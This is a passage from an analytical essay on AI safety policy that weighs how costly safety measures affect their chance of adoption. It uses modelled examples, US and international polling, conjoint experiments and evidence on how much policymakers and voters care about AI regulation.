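There is also a more theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns. In a series on prioritizing research that began with the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of work on such problems should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. The intuition is that if a problem might take anywhere from a few months to many centuries of work, going from one year of work to two is about as likely to solve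 it as going from ten to twenty.

The invented example already follows this pattern for taxes between 5 and 20 percent, where each doubling removes another 10 percentage points of the risk. If the pattern continued, an 80 percent tax would remove 70 percent of the risk instead of 85 percent. The rule then gives the largest drop in the chance of adoption that each doubling could justify.

| Increase in safety tax | Change in risk removed | Worth it if the chance of adoption falls by less than |
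|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 30% to 40% | a quarter |
| 10% to 20% | 40% to 50% | a fifth |
| 20% to 40% | 50% to 60% | a sixth |
| 40% to 80% | 60% to 70% | a seventh |

Each doubling needs a milder political reaction than the one before, even though it requires twice as much extra money or time. This is probably the best theoretical support for moderation. But Cotton-Barratt's result is about work on problems of unknown difficulty, and a safety tax also includes measures such as guards, audits and delay, which may not follow the same curve.

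Companies could test part of this premise by counting the serious faults they find in each week of testing a model. A falling count would suggest diminishing returns, although the last fault could still be the one that causes a disaster. For whole plans, the best available evidence is experts' estimates of how much risk would remain at different levels of effort.

### What happens if safety has a threshold

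Small safety measures might achieve almost nothing until a developer adopts enough of them. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax function has such a threshold in its simplest form, where a technology is either safe or unsafe. If the two smaller plans in the first example fell short of the threshold, they would achieve almost nothing, even with the same chances of adoption.

| Safety tax | Chance of adoption | Risk removed if adopted | Expected risk removed |
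|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 85% | 4.25% |

Now the largest tax is the best choice, even though it has only a 1 in 20 chance of being adopted. Raising the tax from 20 to 80 percent still cuts the chance of adoption to a sixth of what it was, but the higher tax removes 17 times as much risk if adopted.

A similar disagreement came up in the comments on Christiano's post. He had suggested that very good scaling policies, properly carried out, might cut risk tenfold. One commenter found this wild, arguing that the outcome depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and that the effort needed is unlikely to fall within the range people would make in fairly normal circumstances. The commenter concluded that a few years' pause would not help nearly that much.

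Christiano replied that his figure assumed international regulation, and that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He also thought that if safety concerns had halted a $10 trillion industry for years, high effort might be about a thousand times greater than low effort. This is reasonable, but it means that if alignment is extremely hard, much of the policy's value comes from a very large safety tax. The commenter's view doesn't clearly favor large demands either. A threshold supports a large tax only if the tax is enough to cross it, and the commenter expected even a strong international treaty to reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 percent.

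Nobody knows where the threshold is, if there is one, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for moderate plans. Suppose the tax needed for safety is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 80 percent, and that a smaller tax removes no risk while a large enough one removes all of it. The 5 percent plan then has a one in three chance of being enough, the 20 percent plan has a two in three chance, and the 80 percent plan is certain to be enough. Multiplying these by each plan's chance of adoption gives a 20, 20 and 5 percent chance of removing the risk. The two smaller plans again do better than the largest, even though this example assumes a threshold.

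Someone would have to be more than 83 percent sure that nothing smaller would work to prefer the 80 percent plan, if the remaining probability is split evenly between needing 5 percent and needing 20 percent. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he has heard several arguments that a partial victory is worth nothing, but has never understood why he should give any of them a probability as high as 50 percent. At 50 percent, the two smaller plans would score 15 percent each, and the largest would score 5 percent.

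The 83 percent figure depends on the assumed chance of adoption. If the largest plan had a 15 percent chance of adoption instead of 5 percent, anyone more than 50 percent sure that only an 80 percent tax would work should prefer that plan. So two people who agree about the technical problem can still disagree about which plan to ask for, because one is more hopeful about politics.

### How today's plan affects tomorrow's

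The argument so far gives each plan only one chance to pass, but a government that passes a modest law this year can pass a stronger one in three years. What advocates request today can raise or lower the odds of that stronger law.

Christiano expects scaling policies to help because they show regulators what companies already do, build up experience with the necessary procedures and make serious precautions seem legitimate. Karnofsky describes modest measures as prototypes for regulation, with many problems still to fix. In *We're Not Ready*, he also considers the danger that governments will treat company policies as sufficient. He expects governments to treat an industry standard as a minimum if there is strong political support for going further, and thinks that without such support, a standard that includes conditional pauses is a major gain. Critics reply that modest measures can create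 a false sense of security and use up the political will for stronger ones.

Asking for a lot can also affect the chances of later proposals, since it might make strong plans seem more normal or damage the reputation of whoever asked. Karnofsky believes that if Anthropic had endorsed a licensing regime for AI when the idea was popular among safety advocates, it would have lost a great deal of credibility without getting the regime adopted.

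To add this to the model, suppose that if the 80 percent plan isn't already in force, there will be one later chance to pass it, and that it removes 85 percent of the risk whenever it passes. In the first example, let the later chance be 20 percent whatever happens today. If a campaign for the 5 percent plan succeeds, there is a 20 percent chance of eventually removing 85 percent of the risk and an 80 percent chance of removing only 30 percent, which averages 41 percent. If the campaign fails, the average is 20 percent of 85, or 17 percent. The campaign has a 60 percent chance of success, so asking for the small plan first removes an average of 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 17 = 31.4 percent of the risk. The table compares this with asking for the 80 percent plan now, using more invented numbers for the later chance.

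| Case | Ask for the 5% tax first | Ask for the 80% tax now |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold; later chance always 20% | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| No threshold; adopting the small plan cuts the later chance to 5%, and campaigning for the large one raises it to 35% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| Threshold; later chance always 20% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Threshold; adopting the small plan raises the later chance to 35% | 25.4% | 20.4% |

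A request's effect on later politics can reverse either result. In the second case, the large request is better even though measures with a low safety tax work well, because it changes what people will accept later. In the last case, the small plan removes only 2 percent of the risk by itself, but it is the better request because it makes the large plan more likely.

A moderate plan can be worth adopting even if it blocks a stronger one. Suppose that, without a threshold, adopting the 5 percent plan ruled out the 80 percent plan forever. It would remove 30 percent of the risk for certain and give up a chance of removing 85 percent. The 5 percent plan would still be the better choice unless the 80 percent plan otherwise had more than a 35 percent chance of being adopted (30 divided by 85). So the third premise matters most to people who are optimistic about strong measures. The calculation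 also assumes that the chance to adopt the 80 percent plan would come before AI becomes dangerous. If it came later, that plan would be worth less, and the direct benefits of the 5 percent plan would count for more.

Scaling policies are meant to avoid the choice by making the large tax conditional. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model will ever trigger a pause can support the policy because they expect it to impose almost no burden, and someone who puts the chance at 60 percent can support it because they expect a great deal of protection. Karnofsky therefore thinks agreement on conditional pauses could be much broader than agreement on an immediate one. But people who agreed to a policy expecting never to pause have a strong reason to change its terms if a pause is triggered. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that anyone who treats a scaling policy as an ironclad commitment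 is likely to be disappointed.

A survey experiment could test for complacency by telling half the respondents that a modest AI law has just passed, then asking everyone whether they support a stronger one. Researchers could also check whether places with weak rules went on to pass strong ones sooner than places with none. They would have to account for the possibility that places with weak rules were keener on regulation from the start.

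## How public support responds to cost

If public support for a safety measure falls as its cost rises, politicians have a reason to choose cheaper measures. That would support the first premise of the argument for moderation, that governments and companies are less likely to adopt a plan with a larger safety tax. Popularity is only one influence on adoption, since people can support a law without caring much about it, but pollsters have measured popularity far more often than the other influences.

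Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and groups with a stake in the results paid for some of it. Their samples aren't necessarily bad, but these groups chose the questions, and changing the alternative offered in a question about AI can shift the result by 40 points.

### Before anyone mentions a cost

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel on September 24–28, 2026. As a baseline, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

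Other pollsters found similar results earlier in the year. In February, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

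People can give these answers without agreeing to give anything up. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still object to every particular way of slowing it down. The AP-NORC poll hints at what people might be willing to lose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So people rate some of what they would lose in a slowdown below human control of AI. But most also rated economic growth as highly important, and a long enough slowdown could reduce that too.

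### Milder and stricter measures

The simplest test is whether support drops from a slowdown to a pause, and from a pause to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, as moderates would expect.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found only modestly less support for an immediate pause than for slow, heavily regulated development. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. People rated each approach separately, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Among those with household incomes below $50,000,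 the pause was the second most popular approach, ahead of regulating AI like pharmaceuticals.

Of these respondents, 83 percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop "Expert-level AI," which the survey described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled people across many tasks. But the pause question didn't require them to say whether they would still want a pause if it delayed those cures by three years.

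*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a still smaller difference in an academic survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans. The bans were severe, and one item proposed a worldwide ban on data centers large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans.

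Part of this near-tie comes from how the researchers built the averages. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The slowdown score partly cancels this tendency because it included a statement opposing regulation, which the researchers reversed before averaging. The ban score had no such statement. The effect is visible in the average agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", which was 4.90. Average agreement with the same sentence beginning "I oppose" was 3.40, which reverses to 4.60.

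Changing one verb moved measured support by 0.3 points, nearly four times the gap in support between slowing AI and banning it. Without the opposing statement, support for slowing averages 4.89 and the gap grows to about 0.18 points, which is still small on a seven-point scale.

People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of both kinds of policy, and the link was somewhat stronger for bans. Bullock and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk goes with an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in support for bans and 0.49 in support for slowing down. This may help explain the small gap in support between the two policies. A stricter measure costs more but is also meant to give more protection, and frightened respondents may care mainly about protection. None of these surveys can separate the effect of cost on support from the effect of expected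 protection.

### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for strict measures looks much weaker when people have to choose between them and something milder. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10–11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), includes three forced-choice questions that set three approaches against one another. The first was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second was mandatory safety and security standards, which the institute called guardrails. The third would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. The institute called this a ban, but it is a pause, since it would end once that condition was met.

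| Choice | Milder option | Stricter option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a pause | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| Guardrails or a pause | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Majorities of voters preferred guardrails to a pause and to no regulation. The first and last rows imply that at least 44 percent hold both preferences (78 plus 66, minus 100), and the true share is probably higher. Each question offered only two options, so the result doesn't reflect the tendency people often have to choose the middle option from a list of three.

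But support for the pause depended heavily on the alternative. The same description of the pause drew 63 percent support when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when it was guardrails. The institute interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of having no rules more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

The institute found a similar shift on data centers. Respondents preferred banning new data centers in their community to allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent to 21. When the alternative included guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose to allow the data centers. The guardrails in this question included retraining and other help for workers, so they offered some people a direct benefit as well as safety.

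The 66 to 21 result may not measure an aversion to cost. The institute says its central questions pair regulation with the counterargument, but AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, has no counterargument in any of these three. Voters never read that guardrails might raise prices or that a pause might delay new medicines. They did read that guardrails would address extreme risks, including AI "evading human control," though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI stays under control. A voter who believes guardrails will do this has little reason to want a pause, even one with few drawbacks.

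In another item in the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is also a kind of conditional pause, although it would start at a higher level of capability than the one in the forced choices. Support for making developers wait until their systems are demonstrably safe was therefore 21, 63 or 82 percent among the same voters, depending on the question, and any one of these figures could mislead readers if quoted alone.

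An earlier poll by the institute suggests that support for strict regulation has also grown over time. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a survey of 1,228 people on January 19–21, 2025. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on developing more powerful AI, 48 percent chose the ban and 18 percent chose no regulation. By June 2026, support for the stricter option had risen 15 points while support for no regulation had barely changed, so the gain seems to have come from people who had been unsure. The samples and perhaps the wording differed a little, but a change that large is probably at least partly real.

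The January survey also tested a stricter guardrail, which would require a government board to approve models before release. It had 73 percent support, against 7 percent for no regulation. In June, guardrails without the approval board had 78 percent support. Requiring approval seems to reduce support only slightly, if at all.

### What the drop in support implies for a plan

A higher safety tax is worth asking for if it increases the risk removed by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of adoption. If we assume, unrealistically, that a plan's chance of adoption is proportional to its popularity, then how much more risk the stricter plan would have to remove varies widely from poll to poll.

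In the Bryson Gillette poll, support falls from nearly three-quarters for heavily regulated development to just under two-thirds for a pause, so a pause would be the better request if it removed about 15 percent more risk. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, guardrails got 78 percent against no regulation and a pause got 63 percent, so a pause would need to remove about 24 percent more risk than guardrails. Based on the direct comparison between guardrails and a pause, it would need to remove just over three times as much risk as guardrails.

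The right figure depends on what lawmakers would otherwise do. If the realistic alternative to a pause is no law at all, voters' reluctance does little to hurt the pause's chances. If a bill requiring guardrails is already under consideration, the pause has to compete with it and loses badly. Supporters of a pause therefore have an awkward incentive to keep moderate bills off the agenda, even when those bills would reduce risk.

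### Questions that name a cost

Several pollsters have included a tradeoff in their questions, as Gallup did in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The sponsor's mission would, if anything, favor faster development. In the same survey, 79 percent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them wanted both the rules and the lead.

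Pollsters have also asked about other costs. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll on whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports on a choice between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares support for strict regulation because of AI's risks with support for minimal regulation to promote innovation.

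| Poll | Date and sample | What caution might cost | Caution | Speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, US adults | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | May 2025, Americans | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Balara (Fox News) | December 12–15, 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Losing ground to China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Less innovation | 80% | 19% |
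| Rutgers | 2026, Americans | Less innovation | 59% | 25% |

Four of the five results show about 80 percent support for caution, regardless of the stated downside. This is probably not strong evidence that the public would accept any of these losses. Slower development, later breakthroughs and a Chinese lead are very different losses, and people who weighed them would be unlikely to give almost the same answer each time. Many respondents may have heard a choice between being careful and being reckless, and barely considered the downside.

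The wording of the questions encouraged these answers. Few people would argue against getting something right the first time. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which presents caution as the status quo, and didn't specify which rules. Support may have been lower in the Rutgers survey because the word "strictly" put some people off.

The two Fox News polls suggest that some groups' support for caution depends on what they would have to give up. In December, when the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more cautious than those 65 and over. In May, when the alternative was innovation, the younger group was less cautious, with 66 percent putting protecting the public first, compared with 88 percent of the oldest group. Older voters may worry more about China, and younger ones about missing out on the technology. However, each age group is a small part of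 a sample of about 1,000, and the questions differed in other ways.

Better evidence comes from asking people the same question before and after they hear about a cost. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, did this by mid-2024. The share who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. That is a large shift for one piece of information, but 50 percent still preferred limits. Some respondents may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted, and respondents had just heard about a threat from China without a matching reminder of the dangers of AI.

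The AI Policy Institute's June survey used a different test. For several proposals, voters read one argument for and one against before answering, and the arguments against often named a cost.

| Proposal | Main objections that voters read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Required cybersecurity protections | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
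| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% |
| Current government testing with AI companies | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

All five proposals kept a majority, but the less burdensome ones didn't consistently get more support. The government's existing testing arrangement with AI companies, about the lightest measure in the table, did worse than a law requiring tests, even though the objections to the two were nearly the same. Perhaps voters found a legal requirement more reassuring, or thought the current arrangement sounded too cozy. Cybersecurity rules did well despite being the only measure here with an explicit warning that compliance would be costly. International standards did worst,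 which fits the shift that America's New Majority Project found. Voters may have been worried about falling behind China, though they could equally have been reacting to the idea of foreign governments influencing American companies.

None of these costs is quantified. Someone who would accept a six-week delay and someone who would accept a ten-year delay can both tell Gallup that they want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly.

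### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment can avoid some of these problems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg, both political scientists at Swedish universities, registered their main hypotheses in advance.

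Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text before each group of three described both benefits and risks. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI."
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
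- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the features at random, so they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the proposals' other features, and it was similar for the workplace, policing and warfare.

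The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest, because about 43 percent of pairs had the same purpose on both sides. In those pairs, one safety proposal could only beat another. If safety won a share w of the remaining 57 percent, then

0.12 = 0.57 × (2w − 1)

which gives a w of about 0.61. So when one proposal favored safety and the other innovation, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but much narrower than the 80 to 9 in Gallup's poll. Part of the difference comes from pooling seven countries, some of which cared less about safety than the United States did. The other features also influenced people's choices, and both options were forms of regulation. Inattention probably explains little of it. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

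| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically clear | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
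| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

The Chinese results suggest that support for regulation should not be taken as willingness to give up some innovation for safety. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet had the least clear preference for safety over innovation. Their answers leaned toward safety, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072). It was significant without the weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on technology-driven growth.

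In the pooled results, people who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. Leaning left or right made no such difference. The result for perceived risk matches what Bullock and colleagues found in 2023. Public support for safety could therefore shift more with a change in how dangerous AI seems than with a change in which party people support.

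But participants in the experiment weren't told how much innovation a safety proposal would sacrifice, how long it would delay a product or what anyone would pay. The 12 points therefore measure which goal people put first, and can't be converted into the largest safety tax they would accept. The topics are also quite different from the main proposals for frontier AI. Someone who wants safety rules for police software may not support delaying the next frontier model.

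### What experiments on climate policy did differently

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of hypothetical climate agreements. The agreements' features varied at random, including the monthly cost to an average household. Support fell as the cost rose, and it was higher when more countries took part.

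Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer took a similar approach to carbon taxes in *Could revenue recycling make effective carbon taxation politically feasible?* (2019), with respondents in Germany and the United States. They varied both the tax rate and how the government would use the revenue. Higher rates reduced support, but a suitable use of the revenue could offset some of the loss. Trust also mattered in several studies that Bullock and colleagues cite, where people who trusted their government were more willing to support environmental policies that burdened them.

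This design lets researchers change a policy's cost while keeping the rest of the policy the same. In the AI polls, a pause is both costlier and more protective than a set of guardrails, so nobody can tell which difference people are reacting to. But if one climate agreement costs each household twice as much as another and is otherwise identical, any drop in support must come from the cost.

The climate results make it likely that support for AI measures would also fall if people saw a price, but they don't show how fast. Households see a carbon tax on their fuel bills, whereas a two-year delay to a new medicine would be harder to notice. Voters might therefore react less to the losses from slowing AI, at least until a campaign against the policy put a figure on them. But people who use AI every day at work would quickly notice if it got more expensive or stopped improving.

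A comparable experiment on AI would add two features to a design like Lundgren and Tallberg's. The first is a drawback, such as a delay of six weeks, six months or two years before new models come out, or a rise of $2, $10 or $30 in the monthly price of an AI service. The second is how much the measure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so that people don't assume a measure with a bigger drawback must be safer. The experiment could also vary whether China accepts the same rules. The results would show how many points support falls with each extra month or dollar, and how much extra safety would offset that loss. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

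Any pollster could run a cheaper version by adding it to an existing survey. The pollster could put Gallup's question to five random groups, replacing "more slowly" with a different delay in each: one month, six months, one year, five years or ten years. If about 80 percent of every group still chose the safety rules, either the public would accept very long delays or respondents gave little weight to the delay when answering. If support fell steadily as the delay grew, the first premise would have some of the direct evidence it lacks.

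## Why popular measures may not become law

A measure can have 80 percent support in a poll and still never take effect. Enough voters have to care about it that politicians lose something by ignoring them. Some legislators have to believe the problem is real and use their time and influence to advance a bill. In the United States, both houses of Congress then have to pass the bill, usually against organized opposition, and either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. Finally, an agency has to enforce the law. If a measure had, for example, a 70 percent chance at each of these five steps, it would have about a 17 percent chance of getting through them all.

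*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared public opinion with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. Changes that about 80 percent of the public wanted became policy about 43 percent of the time. After Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate, but the 43 percent figure doesn't depend on separating them.

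Being cheap doesn't guarantee that a measure will pass either. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, an advocacy think tank, gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. Advocates have asked for screening for years and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. A moderate safety tax may remove one reason to oppose a plan, but the plan still needs the support of someone in power.

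### What people mention without a prompt

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it. But when Gallup asks an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, only about 1 percent name AI, according to the CeSIA essay. So although nearly everyone has an opinion on AI, few people base their vote on it.

The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Since then, the concern people express when asked about AI directly has been high but fairly flat. In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and the Pew and AP-NORC polls later in the year got only slightly higher figures. Because the samples and wording differ, comparing these polls can rule out a large change but not a small one.

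Salience seems to have risen much more during 2026. The mid-2026 CeSIA essay describes it as low but climbing fast. The best evidence is what people did unprompted. By mid-2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organizing against data centers, and their number had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. In November, data centers were on the ballot in 41 places.

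Campaigns against data centers are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Residents who block a data center may not mind if it is built in the next county, which would not make its AI any safer. Growing public attention therefore helps AI safety plans only if some of it spreads from data centers to the AI models themselves.

In Britain, people who want AI regulation may have disproportionate influence on elections. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a June 2026 survey of 2,774 UK adults, which found that supporters of AI regulation were more likely to vote and to be politically active. They may, however, be voting for reasons other than AI.

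Low salience tends to favor plans with a small safety tax. When voters aren't watching, the companies that would bear a bill's costs follow it most closely, and they have more reason to fight an expensive bill. Public attention may make a legislator willing to impose costs on companies that would otherwise get their way.

### Which harms move people to act

People are much more willing to act on some AI harms than others. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The researchers then measured how willing participants were to act and ranked the harms on an index, where the most mobilizing harm scored 100.

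| Harm from AI | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a statement of intent, though signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts.

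An earlier test had similar results at the bottom of the ranking but not at the top. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, among messages shown to 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, and those about existential risk (the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity) did worst in every demographic group. The top of the ranking may depend on the country and on the week's news. During the British trial, users of the chatbot Grok were making fake nude images of real people, and anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week when that scandal peaked.

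This is awkward for anyone who wants a law against takeover risk. The measures that would reduce it most directly, such as testing frontier models before release, address the harm that is least likely to get people to a meeting. The size of protests fits this pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. At about the same time, a petition against one proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and the developer's project died. (Marching takes more effort than signing, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

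One response is to build a coalition around everyday harms and bring in existential risk later. In a Transformer article, the commentator Anton Leicht objects that existential risk would then drop out of the legislation. The measures that mobilize people, such as data center moratoriums and child safety bills, don't necessarily make frontier models safer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that organized constituencies will shape the result.

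In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This does not answer Leicht's objection, because he is worried that attention to immediate harms will displace attention to catastrophic risk, and more so in legislation than in public opinion. For example, a bill on chatbots for children could easily use up the few weeks that a legislature has for AI.

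### Distrust of government and both parties

Many of the voters who want rules for AI doubt that the government can write or enforce good ones. In the January poll by Fox News, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 36 percent had at least some. The result has barely changed since 2023. Majorities had confidence mainly among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement (57 percent), Republican men (55 percent) and people who called themselves very conservative (52 percent). These groups are also the most likely to approve of the current administration, so trust in a regulator probably depends on who runs it.

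Neither party has an advantage on the issue. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party strategist could see this as a reason to avoid the subject or as a chance to win over the 39 percent.

Distrust of government doesn't seem to stop people from wanting AI regulation. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. Americans prefer that the government, rather than technology firms, make the rules, which suggests that people who distrust the government may distrust the companies more.

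Distrust of regulators probably hurts safety measures most at the enforcement stage. People can support a rule in principle without trusting anyone much, but enforcing it means paying for inspectors, showing them company secrets and letting them stop a product. Voters who think the inspectors will be incompetent or partisan will expect delays and higher prices without much extra safety. They have little reason to object if a legislature later cuts the agency's budget, and opponents of a bill can attack the agency without defending dangerous AI.

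A law can also lose its effect after it passes because officials are reluctant to enforce it. The CeSIA essay warns that the European Union's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties even for clear violations, and says there has been hardly any strong enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media. This is a serious problem for plans with a high safety tax, since companies have more to gain by ignoring them. Rules that outsiders can check, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, depend less on trust in an agency.

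### What policymakers believe

The best survey of American officials is a few years old and covers local ones. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved.

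Democratic and Republican officials expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do. Persuading a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to win support for a law. About 52 percent of the officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent said they were. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years. Local officials can influence state law, but their answers are only a rough guide to Congress, and they were not asked how much cost they would accept.

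Policymakers may also care less about safety than their voters do. Lundgren and Tallberg compared "elite" respondents, who were highly educated and had high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. Elite respondents had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for government over companies as rule-makers. In the same survey, people with more education and income were more supportive of regulating AI in general. The elite comparison was exploratory, and these respondents didn't necessarily have political power, but most legislators and their senior staff would fit the description. If policymakers resemble this group, they may be open to AI laws but still oppose one that would noticeably slow the technology down.

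Belief in the more extreme risks seems to be much rarer. The CeSIA essay describes the path from hearing about a risk to acting on it as a sequence of levels:

- **Level 0:** The policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** The policymaker is convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- **Level 2:** The policymaker actively pushes for measures against it.
- **Level 3:** The policymaker keeps pushing even at some cost, or with few allies.

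By the essay's count, 40 current members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. When the count was 39, it included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. The essay places these public discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3.

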